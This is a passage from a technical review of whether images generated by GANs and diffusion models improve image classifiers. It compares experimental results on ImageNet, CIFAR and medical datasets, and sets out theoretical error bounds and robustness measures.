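| Top-1 accuracy (%) | 5.11 | 15.66 | 32.88 | 39.07 | 42.65 | 40.98 |
| FID (lower is closer) | 20.75 | 14.37 | 9.24 | 7.42 | 11.78 | 28.67 |

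FID and classifier accuracy improve together as the setting rises to 1.00, but not beyond that. The setting of 2.00 has the worst FID in the table, yet a classifier trained on its images was more accurate than one trained on the images with the best FID. Over the whole sweep, the correlation between FID and top-1 accuracy was only 0.16.

A likely reason is that a classifier can tolerate some malformed images but cannot learn from images the generator never produces. The specks in Shmelkov and colleagues' study barely lowered the GAN-train score, which fits this explanation. FID combines the effects of malformed and missing images into one score. It also ignores labels, so a generator that confuses similar classes can still score well.

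FID was even less reliable for comparing different types of generator. Ravuri and Vinyals used VQ-VAE-2 to compress and reconstruct the real ImageNet photographs. The reconstructions looked nearly identical to the originals, and training on them gave a top-1 accuracy of 69.90%. Training on BigGAN-deep images generated at a truncation of 1.00 gave 39.07%, although their FID was slightly better (7.42, compared with 8.69 for the reconstructions).

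FID can still help to choose among the images or settings of one generator, but a good FID is no evidence that the images will improve a classifier. On CIFAR-10, Shmelkov and colleagues found that FID ranked the generators in the same order as GAN-train did, but on CIFAR-100 two GANs with the same FID of 15.6 had GAN-train scores of 45.0% and 26.7%. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, found a strong correlation between FID and classifier accuracy when they varied the sampling settings of one diffusion model. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) compared many ways of choosing generated images for a ResNet-50, using macro-F2, a score that averages over the classes and penalises missed cases more than false alarms. Choosing by FID worked best, with a score of 0.500 against 0.460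 for a random choice, but real images alone scored 0.571.

### How far the gap has closed

With enough effort, a set of BigGAN images can train a classifier much better than a plain random sample does. In *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on 13,000 BigGAN images of ten ImageNet classes. It reached 70.6% accuracy on real photographs, against 88.4% for the same network trained on real ones.

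They then tried three improvements. One adjusted the GAN's input noise to produce images that were difficult for the current classifier, which raised accuracy to 73.6%. Another replaced half of the generated images with new ones after every epoch, which raised it to 78.6%. The third used unlabelled real photographs to recompute the averages the network uses to rescale its internal signals, which raised it to 76.4%. Combining all three gave 85.6%. Training for ten times as many epochs with fresh images and recomputed averages, but without adjusting the input noise, gave 88.8%.

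That last figure is 0.4 points above the real-only result, a difference of two images in a test set of 500. This doesn't show that BigGAN images are as good as photographs, because the training also differed. The classifier saw nearly ten million different generated images over 1,500 epochs, while the real-only classifier trained on its photographs for 150 epochs. BigGAN had also learned from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The experiment shows that a fixed random sample understates what a GAN has learned, and that fresh images recover much of the loss.

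Better generators narrowed the gap on the full 1,000 classes. Azizi and colleagues repeated Ravuri and Vinyals' experiment with images from Imagen, Google's web-trained text-to-image diffusion model, which they had trained further on ImageNet. The table compares their results with earlier ones, including those for CDM, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet.

| Source of training images | Data the generator learned from | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
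|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | ImageNet | 42.65 | 65.92 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | ImageNet | 54.83 | 77.59 |
| CDM | ImageNet | 63.02 | 84.06 |
| Imagen, 256 pixels | Web images, then ImageNet | 64.96 | 85.66 |
| Imagen, 1024 pixels | Web images, then ImageNet | 69.24 | 88.10 |
| Real photographs | – | 73.09 | 91.47 |

Most of the progress since BigGAN came without outside data. CDM, trained on the same photographs as BigGAN-deep, scored 20 points higher, and Imagen at 256 pixels added only two more. Larger Imagen images added another four points, even though Azizi and colleagues shrank them to 256 pixels before training the classifier. They list the reason for this last gain as an open question.

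Later that year, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues reached higher accuracies in *Real-Fake* (2023). They adapted Stable Diffusion to ImageNet, partly by training it to match the average features of real images more closely. A ResNet-50 trained only on its output scored 70.9% with as many generated images as ImageNet has real ones, and 76.0% with ten times as many. These accuracies aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because their training recipe gave 79.6% on real photographs, not 73.09%. With equal numbers of images, the gap to real data was 8.7 points, larger than Imagen's 3.9. With ten times as many generated images, it fell to 3.6 points.

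### Adding generated images to ImageNet

In another experiment, Ravuri and Vinyals kept all the ImageNet photographs and added 25%, 50% or 100% as many BigGAN-deep images. A classifier trained only on the photographs had a top-5 accuracy of 92.97%. Adding images generated at some of the lowest truncation settings raised this by about 0.2 percentage points. All other generated images lowered it, including those from VQ-VAE-2.

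A gain of 0.2 points is smaller than the accuracy change of up to 0.4 points that Ravuri and Vinyals found when they retrained classifiers with a different batch size (the number of images per training step). They don't report repeated runs for the experiments that added generated images.

When generated images are added to the photographs, their ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking for replacement. Images made at low truncation are nearly useless as replacements because they have too little variety to train a classifier on their own. At a setting of 0.20, the classifier reached 5.11% accuracy. The photographs supply that variety when they are kept, so the result depends on how much harm the added images do. Clean, typical images do little harm, but more varied samples include more malformed and mislabelled ones, which interfere with what the classifier learns from the photographs.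 A generator's score in a replacement experiment is therefore a poor guide to how useful its images are as additions.

If the safest images to add are the most typical ones, they probably do little to improve accuracy under distribution shift.

Adding diffusion images worked better. When Azizi and colleagues added one Imagen image per photograph, the accuracy of all twelve classifiers they tried rose by 0.29 to 1.78 points. ResNet-50 rose from 76.39% to 78.17%. Its accuracy with photographs alone is higher here than in the replacement table because they used a stronger training recipe.

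Adding more generated images kept improving accuracy only at very low resolution. With 1024-pixel images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell back to its real-only level at four generated images per photograph and was 2.7 points below that level at nine. With 64-pixel images, accuracy was still rising at nine. Azizi and colleagues suggest that the decline at high resolution may come from a bias in the generator, because the classifier learns more of the generator's errors as the share of generated images grows.

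Some of the benefit may come from the outside data Imagen was trained on, so these gains may not carry over to a closed-set GAN. Kua and Song cite two studies in which real images retrieved from a generator's outside training data worked as well as or better than the generated ones.

### Up to a million extra images on CIFAR-10

In *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, Zheng, Wu and Li (2023) compared two GANs with a diffusion model under the same conditions. The GANs were cDCGAN, an early convolutional design, and the stronger StyleGAN2-ADA. The diffusion model was EDM, which had the best FID on CIFAR-10 at the time. All three were trained only on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues added up to a million images from each to the 50,000 real ones and trained three sizes of ResNet for 100 epochs.

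Each experiment ran twice, with and without standard augmentation, which shifts each real image by a few pixels and flips it left to right at random. This augmentation is routine in training image classifiers and adds almost no computation. The table gives test accuracies in percent for ResNet-50.

| Generator | Standard augmentation | No added images | 100,000 (α = 2) | 300,000 (α = 6) | 500,000 (α = 10) | 700,000 (α = 14) | 1 million (α = 20) |
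|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDCGAN | No | 82.85 | 87.49 | 88.59 | 86.67 | 86.30 | 85.20 |
| cDCGAN | Yes | 94.69 | 94.43 | 93.86 | 93.74 | 93.12 | 92.63 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | No | 82.85 | 90.85 | 92.29 | 92.29 | 92.29 | 91.61 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | Yes | 94.69 | 94.74 | 95.04 | 94.56 | 94.76 | 94.28 |
| EDM | No | 82.85 | 93.29 | 95.29 | 95.95 | 96.10 | 96.64 |
| EDM | Yes | 94.69 | 96.09 | 96.87 | 97.28 | 97.60 | 97.74 |

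Without shifts and flips, even cDCGAN's crude images raised accuracy by nearly six points, and StyleGAN2-ADA's raised it by more than nine. But shifts and flips alone raised it by almost twelve. Once they were in use, the GANs had little left to offer. StyleGAN2-ADA's best gain for any of the three ResNets was 0.46 points, and a million of its images made all three worse. With cDCGAN, accuracy fell in fourteen of fifteen cases. (The paper says that it always fell, but ResNet-34 gained 0.24 points from 100,000 images.)

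A paper that leaves out standard augmentation can therefore report a large benefit from GAN images that would vanish in normal use.

Unlike the GANs, EDM added about three points on top of standard augmentation for all three networks, although it had learned from the same 50,000 images. It is not obvious why images from a generator trained on the same data as the classifier should help. The generator's design may include useful assumptions about what images look like, which the classifier learns from its output. Longer training could also explain the gain. If an epoch covers the whole enlarged set, as it normally does, the classifiers with a million extra images took 21 times as many training steps as the real-only ones. Zheng and colleagues include no real-only classifier with that many steps. But the GAN runs had the same extra steps and still got worse, so longer training alone is unlikely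 to explain EDM's advantage.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that GAN images help when the training set is small and the classifier overfits, meaning that it memorises its training images instead of learning what they have in common. The conclusion agrees with their theory, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because they never made the training set smaller. They used the runs without standard augmentation to represent scarce data, while their GANs still learned from all 50,000 images. Someone with only 5,000 images would have to train the GAN on those 5,000 as well.

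Shmelkov and colleagues found in 2018 that adding GAN images lowered a classifier's accuracy when the GAN had learned from the same reduced training set. They trained SNGAN on subsets of CIFAR-10 and added as many generated images as there were real ones. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0% with 2,500 real images, from 80.9% to 77.9% with 5,000, and from 85.8% to 83.5% with 10,000. When they trained SNGAN on the full training set, its images helped classifiers that had only 2,500 or 5,000 real ones, because the generated images carried information about photographs missing from those subsets. StyleGAN2-ADA, a newer model, works much better with few training images, so the losses might be smaller with it.

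### Six datasets and a fairer comparison with traditional augmentation

In November 2026, Kua and Song ran a much wider set of experiments on adding generated images, without outside data. Their four generators were two diffusion models (DDPM and VP-SDE), a flow model, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older design that gives blurrier images. None of them was a GAN. Kua and Song trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2) and two transformers (ViT and Swin-T) from scratch as classifiers. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually need more data. The experiments varied the mixing ratio α from 0.2 to 8 and averaged each accuracy over three seeds.

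The largest gains were on CIFAR-100. With eight DDPM images per real one, ConvNeXt-V2 rose from 41.92% to 65.71%, ViT from 58.69% to 73.09% and Swin-T from 58.66% to 72.21%. ResNet-18 rose only from 76.66% to 77.11%, and at every lower ratio it was less accurate than with real images alone. On CIFAR-10, the three weaker classifiers gained about 6 to 9 points from DDPM images, while ResNet-18 fell from 94.85% to 94.74%. Even with eight generated images per real one, all three were less accurate than a ResNet-18 trained only on real images, so switching to ResNet-18 would have improved accuracy more than training a generator.

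On the other datasets, the effects were smaller or negative. On MNIST, where the classifiers had almost no room to improve, DDPM images slightly lowered the accuracy of all four. Fashion-MNIST accuracies moved by about a point at most, in both directions. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, ConvNeXt-V2 gained 1.2 points from flow images and ResNet-18 hardly changed. The effects varied most on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images. Eight DDPM images per real one lowered ViT's accuracy by five points, while VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18's by 4.5.

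On CIFAR-10, VAE images did little to improve the accuracy of the weaker classifiers. These images had an FID of 113.9, compared with 11.0 or less for the other generators. With one VAE image per real image, ViT, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-V2 stayed within 0.1 points of their accuracy when trained only on real images, and ResNet-18 lost 1.5 points.

Kua and Song's ResNet-18 results look inconsistent with those of Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained 1.75 points from 100,000 EDM images with standard augmentation, while Kua and Song's lost about 0.3 points with DDPM images at the same ratio. Both studies used shifts and flips, so the different generators are the most likely cause. Kua and Song acknowledge that their DDPM, with an FID of 11.0, is well behind a carefully tuned version at about 3.2. But FID can't fully explain the gap, since StyleGAN2-ADA, with an FID of 2.42,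 barely improved Zheng and colleagues' classifiers.

Kua and Song also kept the number of epochs fixed, so a classifier with eight generated images per real one took nine times as many training steps as the real-only classifier. To separate the effect of the generated images from that of the extra steps, they added a control with the same number of steps. It replaced the generated images with an equal number of real images that they had rotated, shifted, recoloured or otherwise altered, on top of the usual shifts and flips. This traditional augmentation reached most of the largest gains.

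At one added image per real image on CIFAR-10, diffusion and flow images beat the altered-copy control by 0.5 to 1.5 points for the three weaker classifiers, but altered copies were better for ResNet-18. On MNIST, altered copies were better for all four classifiers. Kua and Song trained each generator only once per dataset and amount of real data, so some of the differences between generators may be due to chance, as Lesort and colleagues found with GANs. Even so, comparing against the real-only classifier without accounting for the extra training clearly exaggerates how much generated images contribute.

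### How many generated images equal one real image

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, added either real or generated images to training sets of different sizes. They held back the real images beforehand and retrained the generator for each starting size so that it was never trained on them. This design makes it possible to estimate how many generated images give the same gain as a given number of real ones. According to Kua and Song's summary, closed-set diffusion images helped on CIFAR-10, BloodMNIST and a 100-class version of ImageNet, but less than the same number of real images did.

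The rate depends heavily on the classifier. Kua and Song also retrained their generators on smaller sets, so their CIFAR-10 accuracies show this dependence. The table compares three ways of doubling a training set of 9,000 real images, so the last three columns involve the same number of training steps.

| Classifier | 9,000 real | + 9,000 altered copies | + 9,000 VP-SDE images | + 9,000 more real |
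|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.20 | 87.25 | 86.26 | 90.24 |
| ViT | 69.74 | 72.45 | 74.97 | 77.44 |
| Swin-T | 68.63 | 71.46 | 75.71 | 77.34 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 61.04 | 66.85 | 71.01 | 71.04 |

Generated images improved ConvNeXt-V2, the least accurate of the four classifiers, as much as real images did. They gave Swin-T about 80% of the gain from real images, ViT about 70%, and ResNet-18 about a third, which was less than ResNet-18 gained from altered copies. These figures are for VP-SDE, the best of the four generators, so they are somewhat high for generated images in general.

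Generated images also help ResNet-18 less, relative to real ones, as the number of real images grows. Adding 18,000 VP-SDE images to 18,000 real ones gave about a fifth of the gain from adding 18,000 more real images. With all 45,000 real images, adding diffusion or flow images did not raise ResNet-18 above its real-only accuracy at any number Kua and Song tried, up to 360,000.

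## What theory says about when generated images help

A closed-set generator learns from the same photographs as the classifier, so it is puzzling that its images can raise the classifier's accuracy. Kua and Song's weakest classifier gained almost 24 points on CIFAR-100 from such images. Theory offers several explanations and some conditions for a gain, but these conditions are far stricter than experiments suggest is necessary.

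### Where a gain could come from

According to the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. Training a GAN on 50,000 photographs and sampling from it is a form of processing, so even a million generated images can hold no more information about the world than the photographs did. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this reasoning misleads because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at games from the rules alone. The rules already determine which moves are good, but finding those moves takes an enormous amount of computation. Processing data can therefore increase its epiplexity, their measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. They stress that higher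 epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on unfamiliar data.

A closed-set generator could help in a similar way, by presenting the information in the photographs in a form that a classifier learns more easily. It might do this through regularisation, which keeps a classifier from fitting chance details of its training images. Generated images fill some of the space between the photographs, so the classifier gains less by memorising individual pictures. The classifier may also pick up assumptions built into the generator, whose architecture and training objective favour some images over others even before it is trained on any data. Kua and Song note that they can't separate the benefit of these assumptions from that of restating the training set in their experiments.

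A generator trained on web data also brings in outside information. A fair test compares its images with real ones retrieved from its training data. In the studies that Kua and Song cite, the retrieved images did at least as well as the generated ones. A GAN can also bring in outside information if it was trained on more images than the classifier, as SNGAN was when the classifiers were trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10.

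### Two bounds on the classifier's error

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap between a classifier's error on new real images and its error on its mixed training set. Kua and Song extended this bound in 2026 to excess risk, which is how much worse a trained classifier does on real images than the best classifier the same network could represent. Let P be the distribution of real labelled images, G that of generated ones, n the number of real images and α the mixing ratio. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

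$$\begin{aligned} R_P(\hat f_\alpha) - R_P(f^*) \lesssim\;& \frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, M\, d_{\text{TV}}(P,G) + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)n}} \\ &+ \frac{\sqrt{\alpha n}}{1+\alpha}\,\beta\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{\log n + \alpha\log(\alpha n)}{1+\alpha}\,\beta\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} \\ &+ \frac{M\,\mathcal{T}\log n}{1+\alpha}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \hat R(\hat f_\alpha) \end{aligned}$$

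The sign ≲ leaves out constant factors. R_P is the average loss on real images, f̂_α is the trained classifier, and f* is the best one. M is the largest possible loss on a single image, which is 1 if the loss counts mistakes.

The first term accounts for the error added by training on images from the wrong distribution. It contains the total variation distance d_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G give to the same event. A classifier's error rates on real and generated images cannot differ by more than this distance. The distance is multiplied by twice the synthetic share. The share is doubled because error rates on the mixture can understate the trained classifier's error on real images and also overstate the best classifier's. Zheng and colleagues' bound concerns only one classifier, so it contains the synthetic share once.

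The second term comes from chance in which images end up in the training set. It shrinks as the set grows, and adding a generated image shrinks it as much as adding a real one.

Both terms with β concern stability, where β is the most that the loss on any image can change when one training image is different. A classifier that memorises single images has a high β. More training images usually lower β, which is another way generated images can help. But for deep networks and a loss that counts mistakes, the only certain limit is β ≤ 1. With 50,000 real images and α = 1, the first stability term could then exceed 100, which is useless as a limit on an error rate.

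The term with 𝒯 accounts for how much the generator depends on the training images. 𝒯 is the largest change, in total variation, that replacing one real image can cause in the distribution of the generated set. It is high for a GAN that copies its training images and so adds little new evidence, and it is zero for a generator trained on separate data. The last term is the classifier's error on its training mixture, so it is zero for a network that fits every training image.

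Kua and Song also derive that generated images can't lower the error by more than the excess risk of the classifier trained only on real images. Their ResNet-18 has 94.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it could gain at most 5.15 percentage points from any generator.

### The trade-off in numbers

The discrepancy and sample-size terms alone show the trade-off. This example uses M = 1, δ = 0.05 and one generated image per real one, and ignores the hidden constants. With 50,000 real images, adding the generated ones lowers the sample-size term from 0.0077 to 0.0055. At α = 1 the discrepancy term equals the total variation distance, so the sum of the two terms falls only if that distance is below about 0.002. With 500 real images, the sample-size term falls from 0.077 to 0.055, and the distance must be below about 0.023. When real images are scarce, generated images can therefore help even if their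 distribution is further from the real one.

These limits show the direction of the effect but not its size. Kua and Song estimated each generator's minimum distance from the largest gap between any one classifier's error rates on real and generated images. On CIFAR-10 the minimum was 0.03 for VP-SDE, 0.06 for the flow model, 0.10 for DDPM and 0.77 for the VAE. All four are more than ten times the limit for 50,000 images, yet images from the first three generators improved most of the classifiers. SNGAN, a GAN, also exceeds the limit. In Shmelkov and colleagues' study, its GAN-test score on CIFAR-10 was 5.5 points below the accuracy on real images, which puts the distance at 0.055 or more.

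Total variation also does not distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. In DermaMNIST, two thirds of the real skin images belong to one class, while Kua and Song added equal numbers per class. This difference in class proportions alone makes the total variation distance between the added and real images greater than 0.5. Altered copies of real images, added in the same proportions, had the same mismatch, but adding eight per real image raised the accuracy of all four classifiers.

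As theory predicts, generators with a larger minimum distance tended to help less on five of the six datasets. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because the distances and the gains both depend on the same test errors.

A small dataset doesn't necessarily favour generated images, because scarce data also make the generator worse. Cutting the real images to a fifth raises the tolerable distance by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. When Kua and Song retrained their generators on a fifth of the data, the minimum distance for DDPM rose by more than that, from 0.10 to 0.28 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.13 to 0.72 on MNIST. The smaller sets also gave the generators fewer training steps, so the shortage of images isn't the only cause.

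Another flaw in the two-term calculation is that its sum is always lowest with either no generated images or an unlimited number. For example, if the distance is 0.003 and there are 50,000 real images, the sum is 0.0077 with no generated images, 0.0085 with one per real image, and 0.006 with infinitely many. In the experiments, however, StyleGAN2-ADA images helped slightly in moderate numbers and hurt in large ones.

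Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, found the same flaw in the usual way of setting up the problem. They instead treat generated data as a regulariser. Ordinary ridge regression, a standard way to limit overfitting, pulls the learned function towards zero, and their version pulls it towards the function that the generator represents. For kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples, they obtain

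$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{D + \sigma^2}{n\lambda^2} + \lambda^{2 - 1/(4r)}\, D$$

where λ is the ratio of synthetic to real examples, D is the discrepancy between the generator's function and the true one, σ² is the noise in the labels, and r describes how smooth the functions are. The first part falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the error is lowest at a moderate ratio. The best number of synthetic examples grows roughly as n^{3/4}. With sixteen times as many real examples, the best ratio is therefore about half as high. Shidani and colleagues also found this U-shaped curve on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans, but the exact powers come from a much simpler model than a deep network.

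### The result for GANs

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether generated images can speed up learning, meaning that the bound falls faster as the number of real images, n, grows. This requires the generator's distance from the real distribution to shrink faster than the classifier's own error terms, which fall at about 1/√n for a stable training method. This is difficult because the generator learns from the same n images.

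The simulated data were two Gaussian clouds, so the generator only had to estimate their means and variances. Even with this simple generator, adding no generated samples was always best or nearly best in one dimension with 20 to 500 real samples. But with 100 dimensions and only ten real samples, adding generated samples greatly reduced the gap between training and test error.

For GANs, the bound shrinks at about 1/√n when training uses only n real images, and at about (log n / n)^{1/4} when generated images are added. At 50,000 real images, ignoring constants, these rates give about 0.0045 and 0.12. Halving the first value takes four times as many real images, and halving the second takes more than sixteen times as many. So when real images are plentiful, the theory gives no reason to expect a large gain from GAN images and allows for a loss.

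When training data are scarce and the classifier overfits, GAN images can still improve the bound by a constant factor. This matters most when the error is large. If generated images removed a third of the gap between training and test error, a 30-point gap would shrink by 10 points and a 3-point gap by only 1. Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs fit this pattern.

They go too far, however, in calling it hopeless to use GANs with large training sets. A worse upper limit doesn't prove a worse classifier, and they acknowledge not having shown that their bounds are tight. The theorem also covers only two classes, with a separate GAN for each, and assumes that each GAN can represent the real distribution exactly. In their model, the GAN's noise has as many dimensions as the image, whereas most real GANs start from far fewer random numbers.

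### When generated images don't cover the real ones

A GAN with a few hundred noise values can produce only images that lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. If real images almost never fall exactly on that surface, the total variation distance between real and generated images is 1, its maximum, however lifelike the generated images look. At α = 1, the discrepancy term is then also 1, so the bound allows any error rate.

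*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, October 2026) examines this problem for classifiers trained only on synthetic images. It assumes that an image has the same label probabilities whether it is real or synthetic. If the synthetic distribution covers the real one, meaning that no kind of real image is missing or far too rare, error on real images falls at a similar rate to error on synthetic ones. Without coverage this is not guaranteed, because two classifiers can agree on every synthetic image but disagree on every real image of a missing kind, and no amount of synthetic data can show which is right.

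This holds even when each synthetic image is almost identical to a real one. Bounds based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the images of one distribution must move to match the other, have the same problem unless they also restrict the classifier. Odunlami and colleagues restore a guarantee by limiting how abruptly the classifier's score and the true log-odds of the label can change between similar images. If the classifier is correct on a synthetic image, it is then also correct on every image within some radius, which grows with the classifier's confidence. The excess error is at most the probability that a real image lies outside all these regions.

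To show that the worst case can occur, they used four web-trained text-to-image models, none of them a GAN, to recreate ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. They then trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images together with wrongly labelled real ones. Its error was 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real photographs, so testing it only on synthetic images would not have revealed the failure.

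Normal training is very unlikely to produce such a classifier, since this one learned its mistakes from wrong labels on real photographs. Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 different networks normally on synthetic images alone. Networks with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones, and for one generator the synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error. The theorem is therefore a good reason to test on real images, but it doesn't imply that synthetic training will fail.

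Keeping the real images in the training set limits the error on ordinary test images. With α generated images for every real one, real images make up 1/(1+α) of the mixture, so the error on real images is at most 1+α times the error on the mixture. This limit gets weaker as the share of generated images grows. If the error on new images from the mixture is 2%, the error on real images is at most 4% at α = 1 and at most 42% at α = 20.

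### Which differences do the damage

Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (October 2025) ask in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* which differences between real and synthetic data increase a model's error. They consider one class at a time and describe each image by a list of numerical features. Real and synthetic images can differ in the mean of these features and in their covariance, which measures how much the features vary and which ones vary together. They fit a single linear model to the real and synthetic images together.

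When a model trains on both real and generated images, with many images and many features, its error depends on the covariances of the features but not on their means. For example, the model does worse if generated dogs vary too little in pose, but not if they are all slightly too bright. A difference in means affects only one or two directions among hundreds of features, and the real images are enough to correct it. When the model trains on generated images alone, there are no real images to correct the difference, and the means matter too.

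When there are more images than features, the best synthetic data with a given overall spread have a covariance proportional to that of the real data. When there are fewer, Rezaei and colleagues proved this only for real features that are uncorrelated and equally variable.

The experiment testing this idea used CIFAR-10, with 200 real images per class and a pool of StyleGAN2-ADA images made at two truncation settings. The method picked 800 images per class from the pool, one at a time, always taking the image that brought the covariance of the selection closest to that of the real images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, averaged over ten seeds.

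| Images added to 200 real ones per class | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.36 |
| 800 GAN images, random choice | 49.38 |
| 800 GAN images closest to the real average | 50.04 |
| 800 GAN images, best rival method | 52.83 |
| 800 GAN images, covariance matching | 54.00 |
| 800 real images | 61.08 |

Covariance matching beat random choice by 4.6 points, but its 1.2-point lead over the best rival method is smaller than the spread between seeds. The experiment may also have used outside information. The features came from CLIP, a network trained on web images and their captions, and if the GANs were trained on all of CIFAR-10, their training data included far more than 200 images per class.

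In the linear model, increasing the overall spread of the synthetic data lowers the error further. This seems to conflict with Ravuri and Vinyals' finding that only heavily truncated BigGAN images, with little variety, were safe to add to ImageNet. The results probably differ because the linear model assumes that features and labels are related in the same way in real and synthetic data, which rules out the mislabelled images that come with a GAN's extra variety.

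### What the bounds say about confidence

None of these results is about calibration. Kua and Song's bound holds for any loss with a fixed maximum M, so it could be applied to the Brier score, with M = 2. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a classifier could satisfy the bound while becoming more overconfident. The bound does not apply to ECE, because ECE is not an average of losses on single images. Rezaei and colleagues list calibration as a question for future work.

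### What follows for shifted images

Both bounds also assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the real training images. One step of Kua and Song's proof can be adapted to a shifted target Q, such as photographs from another camera. Let P_α be the training mixture. With unlimited training data, the best classifier for the mixture has an excess risk on the target of at most

$$2M\, d_{\text{TV}}(Q, P_\alpha), \qquad P_\alpha = \frac{P + \alpha G}{1+\alpha}$$

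Without generated images, P replaces P_α, so the limit improves only if the generated images move the training mixture closer to the target.

There is no particular reason for a closed-set GAN to bring the training data closer to the target. Suppose an unusual viewpoint appears in 2% of the training photographs and 20% of the target images, and nothing else differs. The distance is 0.18. If the GAN never generates that viewpoint, adding one GAN image per photograph halves its share to 1% and increases the distance to 0.19. A GAN may move the data closer to some targets by accident, for example if its speckled digits resemble noisy ones. If neither the photographs nor the GAN images include drawings, the distance to a test set of drawings stays at 1.

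Shidani and colleagues extend their theory to the case where synthetic images from the target domain supplement a limited number of real images from outside it. For example, a generator trained on web data can make drawings on request. Their analysis supports careful mixing of real and synthetic images, but whoever trains the classifier has to know the target domain in advance.

Generated images could also help without resembling the target, by making a misleading cue less reliable. For example, a classifier for cows and camels might be trained on photographs in which 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. It can reach 95% accuracy from the background alone, but will then fail on a cow in the desert. If a generator produces both animals equally often on both backgrounds, then at α = 1 the background predicts the animal in only 72.5% of the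 mixture, so learning the animal's shape can improve training accuracy more. A classifier that learns shape could also do better on snow or a city street, even if no training image shows either.

If a GAN copies the photographs faithfully, the background still predicts the animal correctly 95% of the time. If it drops the rare cows on sand and camels on grass, that figure rises to 97.5%. An ordinary class-conditional GAN lets its user choose the animal but not the background, so the user can't directly break the link between them.

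## Tests on corrupted and naturally shifted images

If generated images help only when they bring the training data closer to the test images, a generator trained without drawings should do little to help a classifier recognize drawings. The largest test of this idea used a diffusion model trained on web images, so its main results don't apply to GANs. The test also included a generator trained only on ImageNet, which is much more comparable to a large GAN.

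### Adding Stable Diffusion images to ImageNet

In 2023, Bansal and Grover compared classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs, on an equal number of Stable Diffusion images, and on both sets together. They used five convolutional architectures with three seeds each. To get varied images, they put every class name into 80 prompts, such as "a dark photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a plushie dog".

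Averaged over the five architectures, training on both real and generated images raised accuracy by about 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. It added about 1 point on ObjectNet and almost nothing on ImageNet-V2 or ordinary ImageNet images. Training on generated images alone gave an ImageNet accuracy of only about 30%.

The table gives accuracies in percent for ResNeXt-50, one of the five architectures. The last two rows involve a version of Stable Diffusion that Bansal and Grover trained further on ImageNet.

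| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4 | 68.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 25.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 32.4 | 26.2 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 21.6 |
| Real + Stable Diffusion | 78.4 | 66.5 | 39.4 | 56.2 | 40.1 |
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | 38.1 | 28.0 | 16.7 | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Real + fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | 78.0 | 66.0 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 28.2 |

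For this architecture, adding generated images slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the two test sets made up of photographs. The classifiers trained on both real and generated images also took twice as many training steps, because the number of epochs stayed at 40. But longer training wouldn't explain why accuracy rose only on drawings and renditions.

Bansal and Grover also varied the numbers of real and generated images, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 130,000 photographs. They combined 25%, 50% or 100% of the photographs with generated images equal in number to 50%, 100% or 200% of the full 130,000. Adding images of either kind raised average accuracy on the shifted sets. On the full ImageNet, they kept the total at 1.3 million images and changed only the share that was generated. As that share increased, accuracy on the shifted sets rose at first, but it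 fell by 15 points between 75% and 100%.

### How a poor classifier got a high robustness score

Effective robustness, averaged over the four natural shifts, was 8.6 points for classifiers trained on both real and generated images and 35.6 points for those trained on generated images alone. By this measure, the classifiers trained only on generated images were about four times as robust, although they were far less accurate on ImageNet, at about 30%.

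On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, classifiers trained only on photographs got 20.5% of the images right, and those trained only on generated images got 3.3%. The second group still had an effective robustness of +25.5 points, so the fitted line must have predicted an impossible accuracy of 3.3 − 25.5 = −22.2%. The line was fitted to standard classifiers, which are far more accurate, and it falls below zero long before ordinary accuracy drops to 30%.

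The same thing happened on natural shifts. The ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated images had an effective robustness of 49.9 on ObjectNet, but its accuracy there was only 19.4%, so the predicted accuracy for a classifier with its ImageNet score was around −30%. Most of the 35.6 points therefore come from the low prediction of the fitted line. A better comparison would be a classifier trained on so few photographs that it also scored about 30% on ImageNet.

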